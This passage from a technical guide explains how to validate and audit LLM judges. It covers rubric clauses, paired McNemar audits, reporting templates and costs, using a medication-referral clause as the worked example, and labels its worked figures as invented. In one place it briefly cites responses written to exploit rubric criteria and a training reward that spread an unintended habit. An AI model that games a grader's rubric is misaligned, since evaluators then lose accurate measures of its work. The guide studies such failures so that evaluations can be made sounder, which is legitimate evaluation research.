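Human disagreement can also make a judge look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 400 messages in which programmers described changes to their code. Six raters had scored how well each message explained the reason for the change, from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to only 21% of the messages, and on half of the 400, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

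On that contested half, GPT-4's agreement with the median human score was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle several raters. The raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40, but this comparison favors GPT-4 because a median is steadier than any one person's score. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was not statistically significant.

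Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges. Across all items on each of three software benchmarks, they agreed with the median less closely than a single held-out rater did. Even on code summaries whose content all three raters had scored identically, the judges' agreement was only 0.52 to 0.68. The team reused prompts from the original studies, so the newer models might do better with prompts written for them. Still, these results are a reason to report clear and contested items separately, because a mismatch is probably the judge's error on a clear item but may be a reasonable reading on a contested one.

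Some items have no single right label. An answer that omits one small step might fairly get a 3 or a 4, but a rater who has to pick one score can't record that both are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by methods that allow several correct ratings. One remedy is to let raters mark every score they would defend.

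### What to report beside the agreement figure

Changing a judge prompt often first alters the balance between false alarms and misses. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a different judge prompt mainly reduced false alarms, by an amount that depended on the judge. GPT-5.4 had raised the most false alarms under the original prompt. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, reports that adding examples moved judges' thresholds but did not always improve agreement. One judge, Fanar, missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm without examples and about five with them.

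Breaking agreement down by label can reveal a different problem that doesn't show in the overall rate. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a judge matched one human rater on 72 of 105 responses. It matched the rater on 35 of the 38 responses the rater had labelled as compliance, but on only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help.

A useful report therefore includes:

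- The numbers of false accepts and false rejects. Counts are better than rates alone, because an eight-to-two split among ten errors could easily be chance.
- For scores, how often the judge and people gave each one, and the average difference with its sign.
- Results for each topic and each system that wrote answers, with the number of items, since errors on a small topic barely move the total. Yang and colleagues recommend such breakdowns even for very accurate judges.
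- How often people agreed with one another on the same items.
- How the developer chose the labelled items, and whether anyone had used them to adjust the prompt.
- The exact judge model, prompt and settings.

For an accept-or-reject judge, the figures can fit in a few lines. These are invented:

```
Items: 400, drawn at random, not used to write the prompt
Agreement: 88%  (two human raters with each other: 90%)
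Accepted: judge 67%, people 61%
False accepts: 36    False rejects: 12
Good answers accepted: 232 of 244
Flawed answers rejected: 120 of 156

Topic        Items   False accepts   False rejects
Cooking       200         14               6
Travel        160         12               6
Medicines      40         10               0
```

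## Reviewing clauses that apply to one topic

In the invented figures above, the judge does worst on the smallest topic. It wrongly accepts 10 of 40 answers about medicines, although its overall agreement with people is 88%. A developer who found a similar weakness in a pairwise judge might add a clause for that topic alone:

```
For questions about medication, prefer the answer that refers
the reader to a clinician.
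```

The effect of this sentence depends on which questions the judge treats as being about medication, and on how many faults it overlooks in an answer that includes a referral. A reviewer could approve the sentence in seconds without checking either, since few people would object to it.

### Why rubrics contain topic clauses

Topics differ in what a good answer needs. Precision matters more in an answer about a missed dose, where vagueness can put someone in hospital, than in one about a wine stain, where it may ruin a shirt.

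General criteria can also miss errors that a specialist would anticipate. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected the AI-written summaries that Google showed in September 2026 for about 3,500 HealthBench questions. GPT-4.1 then graded them against criteria written by physicians. On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the summaries passed, but 28% of those made a specific claim that physicians had listed in advance as inaccurate or potentially harmful. One listed claim was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

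Some HealthBench criteria, such as the general check for factual errors, apply to many questions. Physicians wrote most of the others for a single question each, so those can't affect the verdict on any other question. A judge that handles new questions every day has no criteria written for each one, so its rubric needs conditions such as "for questions about medication". Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) study reusable rubrics of this kind in *PReMISE*. They count "unambiguous scope", meaning that a criterion's wording makes clear where it applies, among five basic properties of a sound criterion.

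### Whether the clause does what its author says

A reviewer needs to know the purpose of the clause as well as its wording. Suppose the author's note reads "Send people to a clinician when a mistake with a medicine could hurt them." The clause covers more than that:

| Question | Within the clause as written? | Within the author's purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets? | Yes | Yes |
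| I missed a dose of warfarin. Should I take two today? | Yes | Yes |
| When did aspirin first go on sale? | Yes | No |
| How do antibiotics kill bacteria? | Yes | No |
| Should I take vitamin D in winter? | Unclear | Unclear |
| How much protein does a runner need? | No | No |

Read literally, the clause favours a history answer that ends with "ask your doctor" over a better one that doesn't. If the author wanted to stop the judge from accepting wrong doses, the clause fails to do that because it rewards referrals instead of correct doses.

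The reviewer can also estimate how many verdicts the clause should change. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, 94.9% of the summaries for emergency questions referred people to care with appropriate urgency. If each answer in a pair independently has a 95% chance of including a referral, only one of the two answers will include it in about one pair in ten (2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095). In most other pairs, the clause should not change the verdict.

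If the edit nevertheless changes a third of the medication verdicts, and noise can't explain it, the clause has some other effect. It may have made the judge favour cautious answers in general. Referrals are probably less common in answers to ordinary medication questions than in answers about emergencies, so the reviewer should count them in the actual answers.

### Whether it reaches nearby topics

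Nutrition and exercise are topics closely related to medication, so a judge might start rewarding referrals there too. There seems to be no direct test of this, but several studies suggest it could happen.

In the closest study, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 judges decide whether research reports and records of coding agents met individual criteria. They compared 2,458 verdicts per judge with human labels, then read the errors of the strongest models. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was "frequently turning optional or untriggered conditions into requirements". It was also the most accurate judge on those records, at 89.4% after adjustment for class imbalance, so even an accurate judge can make this error often.

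The direction of the errors depended on the judge and the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook missing steps in the coding records. On the research reports, GPT-5.4 became more lenient, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. A clause written for one topic may therefore affect verdicts on other topics with some judges but not others. Peng and colleagues do not report how many errors came from conditions that didn't apply.

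The output format may have contributed. The coding prompt allowed only "success" or "fail", and neither fits well when a requirement's condition never arose. A developer can add a third verdict, "does not apply", and have the program leave that criterion out of the score. *AdaGuard* (2026) instead gives full marks in a similar case in its guide for scoring models that check text against a safety policy. If the policy has no exceptions, the model automatically gets 5 out of 5 for recognizing them. This avoids an unfair penalty but can raise the total score.

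Models also misapply conditions when they answer questions themselves. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) compares 14 models on questions with an unstated constraint and on matched questions without it. Several, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to answer as if the constraint applied even when it was absent. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B applied it too rarely. These results are only indirect evidence about judging, where the rubric states the condition.

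A vague condition makes the problem worse. Roy and colleagues audited six sources of rubrics, and two of them produced criteria so general that they applied more often to prompts from other collections than to prompts from their own, by 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points. In the safety study by Weng and colleagues, moving exceptions had an effect, which suggests that a limit's position in the prompt may matter and that even a precise limit may not hold.

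A reviewer can check whether a clause is affecting verdicts outside its topic by reading the judge's reasons on a few nutrition and exercise questions. If the question is about protein, a reason such as "Answer B is better because it recommends seeing a doctor" is a warning sign. Finding no such reasons is weaker evidence that the clause is staying within its topic, since stated reasons can mislead.

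### Whether it outweighs accuracy

Including a referral is often easier than getting the medicine right. The summaries that Agnoli and colleagues studied earned 54.2% of the available accuracy points but referred appropriately 94.9% of the time, though the two figures cover different sets of questions. On questions the team classed as high-risk, the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 52.4%, and it fell to 35.9% without the referral criteria. Part of that drop may come from questions with few other criteria, but referrals clearly raised many of the scores.

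The weights in a rubric can make this worse. Here is an invented set of three criteria for medication answers, with two choices of weights:

| | Referral weighted heavily | Dose weighted heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Weight: the dose is correct | 4 | 8 |
| Weight: the instructions are clear | 1 | 1 |
| Weight: the answer refers the reader to a clinician | 5 | 1 |
| Score if only the dose is wrong | 60% | 20% |
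| Score if only the referral is missing | 50% | 90% |

Under the first set of weights, an answer with a dangerous dose scores higher than a correct answer with no referral. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calculates a similar figure for whole rubrics, which is the largest share of the score an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion.

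They also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by playing five experts per task, so some of these rubrics may reflect reasonable disagreement with the model. But even an experienced author can get the weights wrong, so a reviewer should calculate a few scores by hand.

*Rubricon* (2026) recommends checking whether an answer could fully satisfy a criterion and still be wrong about the central question. If it could, the paper advises dropping the criterion or giving it only minor weight. The medication clause fails this check because an answer can name the wrong dose and still satisfy the clause by recommending a pharmacist.

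That advice is too strict for emergencies. If someone describes chest pain, telling them to call an ambulance may matter more than naming the right cause. A referral can deserve a high weight in such cases, but that weight belongs in a separate clause that covers only emergencies.

For ordinary medication questions, the referral works better as a tie-breaker:

```
If a question asks which medicine to take, how much to take or
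what to combine it with, compare the answers on accuracy first.
If they are equally accurate, prefer the one that explains when
to ask a pharmacist or doctor.
For all other questions, including questions about nutrition and
exercise, ignore this rule.
```

The last sentence makes the limit explicit, but it also mentions the two topics that the clause should not apply to. It should be tested to see whether it helps a particular judge.

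Repairs of this kind have some experimental support. Roy and colleagues rewrote criteria with edits that included stating when a criterion applies, capping the score, and preventing strengths elsewhere from making up for a serious fault. The share of responses written to exploit a criterion that received a high score while violating its intent fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement between judges hardly changed. The experiment does not show how much each type of edit contributed.

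### Why overall agreement barely moves

A general test set is a poor way to check a topic clause, because few of its items are on the topic. Suppose 2% of 1,000 test items are about medication, and the new clause changes 30% of the verdicts on them:

```
medication items:             1,000 × 0.02 = 20
changed verdicts:             20 × 0.30 = 6
largest change in agreement:  6 / 1,000 = 0.6 points
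standard error at 80%:        √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.3 points
```

Overall agreement moves by the full 0.6 points only if all six changes go the same way, towards or away from the human labels. Even then, it moves by less than half its standard error, the typical error from sampling.

Comparing the old and new verdicts item by item is more sensitive, because the judge scores the same items under both prompts. But if the judge changes 2% of its verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, the six medication changes will be mixed with about 20 others. Sorting the changes by topic would reveal a cluster, but with only 20 medication items, the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

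Making the general test set larger is an expensive solution. The table assumes the same 30% change on medication items and 80% agreement:

| Test set | Medication items | Changed verdicts | Largest change in agreement (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 general items | 20 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 18,000 general items | 360 | 108 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 200 medication items | 200 | 60 | 30 | 2.8 |

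The share of medication questions in the test set may also differ from the share in real use. If 40% of the questions a pharmacy's assistant receives are about medication, the same clause would change 12% of all verdicts.

Ding and colleagues found in 2026 that rubric edits that preserved a judge's agreement with a benchmark still lowered its accuracy in another domain, by up to 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness.

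A clause that applies to one topic therefore needs a test set on that topic and separate sets on related topics. In this example, the developer needs human-labelled questions about medication, nutrition and exercise, and can use them in the same before-and-after test as for any other edit.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall and on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, so each item needs labels from more than one physician.

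### How often this happens by accident

Nobody knows how often an ordinary rubric edit shifts verdicts on one topic without its author noticing. To find out, researchers would need the edit histories of many rubrics in use and enough labelled items on each topic to detect a shift.

In the closest comparison, Ding and colleagues also tuned rubrics for benchmark accuracy alone, without trying to change verdicts elsewhere. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset pair, accuracy in the other domain fell in seven and rose in four, with changes from −4.7 to +8.1 points. Side effects can therefore be sizeable and go either way. But the judges were older models (Qwen3-14B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3), and some of the smaller changes may be noise. Each test also covered a broad domain, so the results don't show what happens when someone edits a clause about one topic.

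OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an accident in training. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only when training that personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the personality as in samples with it.

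OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from a judge with a written rubric, so the case shows only that a habit rewarded under one condition in training can appear under others. Staff and users noticed this habit because the word was odd. A slight preference for referrals in answers about nutrition would be much harder to spot.

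## Testing an edit before it is adopted

A developer can test an edit by comparing the verdicts that one judge gives on the same items under the old and new prompts. In this test, called a counterfactual audit, only the prompt changes. It has seven steps:

1. Write down what the edit should change, what it should leave alone and which result would justify adopting it.
2. Collect items on the edit's topic, on nearby topics and on unrelated ones.
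3. Run the old prompt twice and the new prompt twice on every item.
4. Run an equivalent rewrite of the old prompt, to see how much ordinary rewording moves the verdicts.
5. Run a deliberately stricter version, to check that the judge reads the rubric.
6. Remove each new clause from the new prompt in turn and run what is left.
7. Have people label the items whose verdicts flipped, without telling them which prompt gave which verdict.

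### Stating the aim and choosing the items

The prediction has to come first because almost any pattern of changes can look intended afterwards. Weng and colleagues, for example, decided before their tests that an excess flip rate above 5 points would matter in practice. Here is an invented plan for an edit that adds the medication clause and a second sentence, "Prefer plain language to technical terms":

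```
AIM OF THE MEDICATION CLAUSE
Send people to a clinician when a mistake with a medicine
could hurt them.

SHOULD CHANGE
Medication questions, towards the answer that refers the reader
to a clinician.

SHOULD NOT CHANGE
All other questions. Allow a net shift of 5 points either way.

ADOPT IF
People prefer the new verdict on clearly more than half of the
medication pairs that flip, and other topics stay within 5 points.
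```

The clause matters most when only one of the two answers includes a referral, so each medication pair should contain exactly one referring answer. Every flip is then either towards that answer or away from it. The nearby set can use nutrition and exercise questions chosen in the same way. For the unrelated set, the developer could use questions about car repairs or tax in which one answer recommends a mechanic or an accountant. These would show whether the judge had started to reward deferring to experts in general. In each set, the referring answer should come first in half of the pairs.

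A model can help find questions, but it should not decide the correct verdicts. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, a model tried to repair a rubric for grading security reports by writing its own test reports, each with an intended verdict. In every round, the judge agreed with at least 71 of the 72 intended verdicts. Yet with this rubric the judge still passed only 5.6% of the correct reports, because the model had written the tests to its own standard. One revision based on 36 labelled reports raised that figure to more than 80%.

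### Using the extra versions of the prompt

A developer can compare the edit with a rewrite of the old prompt that keeps its meaning. If the rewrite flips 4% of verdicts beyond noise and the edit flips 5%, most of the edit's effect may come from rewording.

The stricter version helps catch a judge that ignores its rubric, since such a judge will also look stable under the rewrite. If the judge accepts or rejects answers, the stricter version should produce more rejections. A pairwise judge cannot reject both answers, so its stricter version might instead make any answer with a factual error lose to one without.

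Removing clauses shows which part of an edit caused a change. If the edit adds only one clause, the old prompt is the version without it. A checklist with separate yes-or-no answers needs no new judge calls, because a program can drop one check from the stored answers and recalculate the verdicts. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* found that the answer to one check hardly depended on how many others were present. Answers changed 2.1% to 3.5% of the time when the checklist was longer or shorter, compared with 0% to 3.2% when the same checklist was run again.

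Removing clauses one at a time can miss overlaps. If two checks fail the same flawed answer and no other check does, deleting either one doesn't change the verdict, but deleting both lets the answer pass. A check that catches nothing in the test set may still guard against a fault that the set doesn't contain.

### Testing the direction of the flips

Let b be the number of verdicts that move towards the referring answer, c the number that move away from it and n the number of pairs:

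```
net shift = (b − c) / n
```

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, estimates how likely chance alone is to produce a gap between b and c at least as large as the one observed. The test uses only the pairs that flipped, so the effective sample size is b + c, not n, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains for comparisons of AI systems.

In its exact form, the test treats each flip as a coin toss, which suits the judge's own noise. Suppose the judge picks the referring answer with probability p under both prompts:

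```
chance of a flip towards it  = (1 − p) × p
chance of a flip away from it = p × (1 − p)
```

The two chances are equal, so noise adds flips in both directions at the same rate. It can hide a real shift but does not favour either direction. These are the most even splits that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

| Flips | Split needed | p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None is enough | |
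| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 |
| 35 | 24 to 11 | 0.041 |

A small sample may not produce such a split even when a bias is real. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, calculates how one-sided a bias must be for the test to detect it 80% of the time. With nine flips, the bias would have to send 91% of them one way on average, while 75% would be enough with about 30 flips.

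The exact test is somewhat too cautious in small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For a split of 9 to 4, this lowers p from 0.27 to 0.18.

Pairing the verdicts saves many judge calls. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many items as a formula for two independent samples would require.

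McNemar's test cannot detect an edit that flips many verdicts equally in both directions. The excess flip rate can, so an audit needs both.

### Margins of error and small shifts

A p-value does not give the size of a shift, so the developer also needs a margin of error. One method is to resample the items:

1. Draw 100 pairs at random from the 100 in the set, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the runs for each drawn pair together, and recalculate the net shift.
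3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

Resampling should keep the runs on each pair together because their verdicts are not independent. Treating 200 verdicts on 100 pairs as 200 separate pairs would make the confidence interval too narrow. If several pairs share a question, they should be drawn as a group.

With one run per prompt, this formula gives nearly the same interval when there are enough flips:

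```
standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n
95% interval   = net shift ± 1.96 × standard error
```

Before the audit, the developer can estimate the smallest net shift that it would detect 80% of the time:

```
smallest detectable shift ≈ 2.8 × √(share of pairs that flip / n)
```

If 13% of 100 pairs flip, the smallest shift the test can reliably detect is about 10 points. It might still detect a smaller shift, but would miss it more often. Detecting a 5-point shift at the same flip rate would take about 410 pairs.

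Suppose a judge changes 5% of its verdicts when given an identical prompt again. Weng and colleagues calculate that detecting an excess flip rate of 5 percentage points then takes about 185 items, and detecting an excess of 3 points takes 477.

### Testing many topics

If a developer tests 20 topics separately at the 5% level and the edit affects none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests (0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025). A topic would then need at least ten flips to count as significant, even if all went in one direction.

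*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that language models don't mention, applied this correction to McNemar tests of many concepts. It used 766 to 2,500 pairs per concept and detected effects as small as 1.5 to 2.2 points.

The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings instead of trying to prevent every one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* applied it to 11 results on the effects of replacing a judge with a newer version. One apparent shift towards stricter judging had a p-value of about 0.045 and was not significant after the correction.

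A developer can also reduce the number of tests. *Qistas* runs significance tests only on broad groups and describes the results for single domains. Its program labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample". For a judge prompt, the developer could run one test on each of the three item sets and list the results for single topics underneath for inspection.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer runs the audit on 100 medication pairs, 100 nutrition and exercise pairs, and 200 unrelated pairs. The table compares the first run of the old prompt with the first run of the new one:

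| Item set | Towards the referring answer | Away from it | Net shift (points) | 95% interval | Flip rate on an identical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 32 | 3 | +29 | +19 to +39 | 7% |
| Nutrition and exercise | 15 | 3 | +12 | +4 to +20 | 7% |
| Unrelated | 7 | 6 | +0.5 | −3 to +4 | 6% |

Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 32 to 3 about four times in ten million. For nutrition and exercise, p is 0.008, below the threshold of 0.017 for three tests. The edit therefore affects both medication questions and nearby topics. On unrelated questions, the flips are split almost evenly and barely exceed noise, and the whole interval lies within the 5-point limit.

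The extra versions of the prompt help explain the result. The equivalent rewrite of the old prompt moves 6 medication verdicts towards the referring answer and 5 away from it, so ordinary rewording does not explain the shift. Among 50 medication pairs in which only one answer has a factual error, the judge prefers the faulty answer 18 times under the old prompt and 5 times under the stricter one, so it does read the rubric. Removing the new sentences one at a time gives these splits against the old prompt:

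| Version of the new prompt | Medication | Nutrition and exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Both new sentences | 32 to 3 | 15 to 3 |
| Without the medication clause | 5 to 4 | 4 to 4 |
| Without the plain-language sentence | 31 to 4 | 14 to 3 |

The medication clause accounts for nearly all of the shift.

Developers should count unreadable outputs separately. Suppose the new prompt also produced unreadable output on four more medication pairs. Even if the developer counted all four as moves away from the referring answer, the split would be 32 to 7, which would rarely happen by chance (p < 0.001). Bellibatlu and colleagues also record refusals separately from malformed output, because the two need different fixes.

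To find out whether the new verdicts are better, two pharmacists read the 35 medication pairs whose verdicts flipped, mixed with some whose verdicts did not. They know the aim of the clause but don't see the prompts or verdicts, and they choose the better answer in each pair. Their choices match the new verdict on 10 of the flipped pairs and the old one on 25 (p = 0.017). They also match the old verdict on 13 of the 18 flipped nutrition and exercise pairs.

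Only the flipped pairs need labels to compare the two prompts, because on every other pair both prompts are right or both are wrong. Agreement with the pharmacists on the medication set has fallen by (25 − 10) ÷ 100, or 15 percentage points. In a general test set where 2% of items resembled these, the same drop on those items would lower overall agreement by only 0.3 points.

The edit fails both conditions in the plan, so the developer rejects the medication clause. The plain-language sentence has not caused a shift towards referrals, but it still needs its own audit on pairs where one answer is plainer than the other.

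The 29-point shift applies only to pairs with exactly one referring answer. If these pairs make up a tenth of all medication comparisons and the clause has no net effect on the rest, the overall shift is about 3 points.

### An inconclusive audit

The developer now tries the narrower clause, which compares accuracy first and uses the referral only to break ties. The first audit shaped this version, so testing it fairly requires new pairs. These numbers are also invented:

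| Item set | Pairs | Towards the referring answer | Away from it | Net shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 100 | 9 | 4 | +5 | −2 to +12 |
| Nutrition and exercise | 100 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −5 to +5 |
| Unrelated | 200 | 6 | 7 | −0.5 | −4 to +3 |

The pharmacists prefer the new verdict on 8 of the 13 flipped medication pairs and the old one on 5, which could easily be chance (p = 0.58).

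Other topics stay within the 5-point limit, though nutrition and exercise barely do. On medication questions, the result is consistent with the clause having no effect, but also with it shifting verdicts by 12 points. With 13 flips, the audit could reliably detect only shifts of about 10 points or more, so it would be wrong to report that the clause has no effect.

The plan required clear evidence of improvement, so the developer keeps the old prompt for now. If the clause matters enough, the next step is an audit with about 400 new medication pairs. Adding pairs to the old set and testing again until the result is significant would raise the risk of a false alarm. A developer who wants to check results along the way should plan those checks in advance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* did this with the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which requires much stronger evidence at early checks than at the last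 one.

### The Judge Card

Weng and colleagues designed the Judge Card, a template for reporting how a judge responds to changes in its policy. It lists:

- the exact judge model and the date of the audit
- the policy and the test items
- the temperature, output format and rule for retries
- the flip rate on an identical prompt and the number of repeats
- the excess flip rate for each kind of rewrite, with margins of error
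- the flips between strict and lenient policies, by direction
- the share of flips that fall on clear cases under equivalent rewrites
- the number of unreadable outputs

An optional breakdown shows results by type of risk. In the team's tests, GPT-5.4-mini was most sensitive to rewording on operational and ethical risks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on unauthorized access, although some categories had as few as 15 items.

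The card also includes the team's score from 0 to 1, which is harder to interpret than the separate results. The score combines excess flips, flips in the wrong direction and flips on clear cases. The team acknowledges that the weights reflect its own view of how serious each failure is. It chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst result would score close to zero.

These choices affect the conclusions. With a multiplier of 3 instead of 5, GPT-5.6-sol's score would rise from 0.54 to 0.72, and its label would change from "Fragile" to "Moderate". If the score left out the share of flips on clear cases and weighted the other two parts equally, GPT-5.6-sol would get a perfect 1.00 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.95, reversing their order. When the team tried 2,000 random sets of weights, GPT-5.4-mini came first almost every time, but that check covered only the four small judges.

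The score can also change a lot between audits. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.28 at first, 0.48 when the team repeated the test later, and 0.66 under a second policy, where it ranked highest of the four. The separate results on the card are therefore more useful than the score. When testing an edit, the developer should also add to the card the verdicts that flip between the old and new prompts, grouped by topic and direction.

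### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the research organization RAND that automates a different kind of test. Given a set of items and a judge, the tool uses a language model to alter the answers. Some alterations change only the layout, wording or length, so the score should stay the same. Others deliberately make the answer violate the rubric, so the verdict should flip. The tool can also repeat items unchanged and write new answers to fit each score level.

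The harness changes the judged text but not the rubric, so by itself it cannot show whether a rubric edit biases the labels. A developer could still run it with the original and edited prompts to check whether the edit has made the judge more sensitive to length or layout.

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and found none of them reliable on every benchmark. They conclude that layout changes affect judges more than paraphrasing does, but the evidence for this is weak. On student essays, the judges gave the expected score to 60% of paraphrased answers, 35% to 53% of answers with a new layout, and only 38% of unaltered copies, so much of the apparent layout effect may be noise or ordinary scoring error. Most tests used ten items, so one item could change a judge's result by 10 percentage points.

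The tool lets people accept, edit or reject the altered items before the judge sees them. This mattered for AI agent transcripts, where reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 that were meant to break the rubric.

### What an audit costs

The first worked audit would need 2,500 judge calls:

| Version of the prompt | Pairs | Runs | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| New | 400 | 2 | 800 |
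| Equivalent rewrite of the old prompt | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Stricter version, medication only | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Two versions with one clause removed, medication and nearby topics | 200 | 1 each | 400 |

If each call reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100, the audit would cost about $31 at the prices Dev and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.5 ($5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written). Another 1,000 tokens of private reasoning per call would raise the cost to about $94. By comparison, the main tests by Weng and colleagues took eight calls per item, or 1,600 calls for 200 items.

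A smaller audit could run only the old and new prompts, twice each, on the medication pairs and the nearby pairs. That takes 800 calls and can reveal a shift in verdicts, but it cannot show whether the shift came from the clause's meaning or from ordinary rewording.

Human labels usually cost far more than model verdicts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a separate RAND report, found that a model could grade for less than a thousandth of what non-expert people cost. Labelling only the flipped pairs and a small sample of the others therefore saves most of the expense. For the 66 flipped pairs from the first audit and 34 unflipped ones, two people each spending three minutes per pair would need ten hours in total.

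### What an audit cannot show

An audit covers only the topics in its item sets. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, a rubric revision passed a test on four simulated cloud systems because it changed no verdicts on them. On eight other systems, the same revision cut the pass rate for correct reports from 95.8% to 70.8%. Adding a random sample of real items helps catch broad side effects, but a topic that makes up 0.5% of real use will supply only about one item in 200.

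The control also depends on the rewrite being equivalent to the original. Bellibatlu and colleagues use a program to check that two instructions specify the same set of answers and that "yes" means the same thing in both, but they note that this does not prove the instructions call for the same judgement. The automatic check in Weng and colleagues' tool is similarly limited, since it covers length, whether the text has changed and whether certain keywords are present. If the control changes many verdicts, people should compare the two wordings before attributing the changes to the judge.

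Finally, a test result applies only to the judge used in the test. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a judge of research proposals. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked 30% changed. Two runs of a single version would also have changed about 45% of that group on average, so the replacement accounts for roughly 14 percentage points.

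A paraphrase of the prompt partly restored the spread of the new version's scores but made no difference to the old version's. A rewrite that proves harmless in an audit of one judge may therefore affect the next. The paper recommends running about 200 calls on a saved set of items before switching to a new judge. Developers can also use this check to see whether the clause's effect has changed, by including medication, nutrition and exercise pairs in the set and running it with and without the clause.
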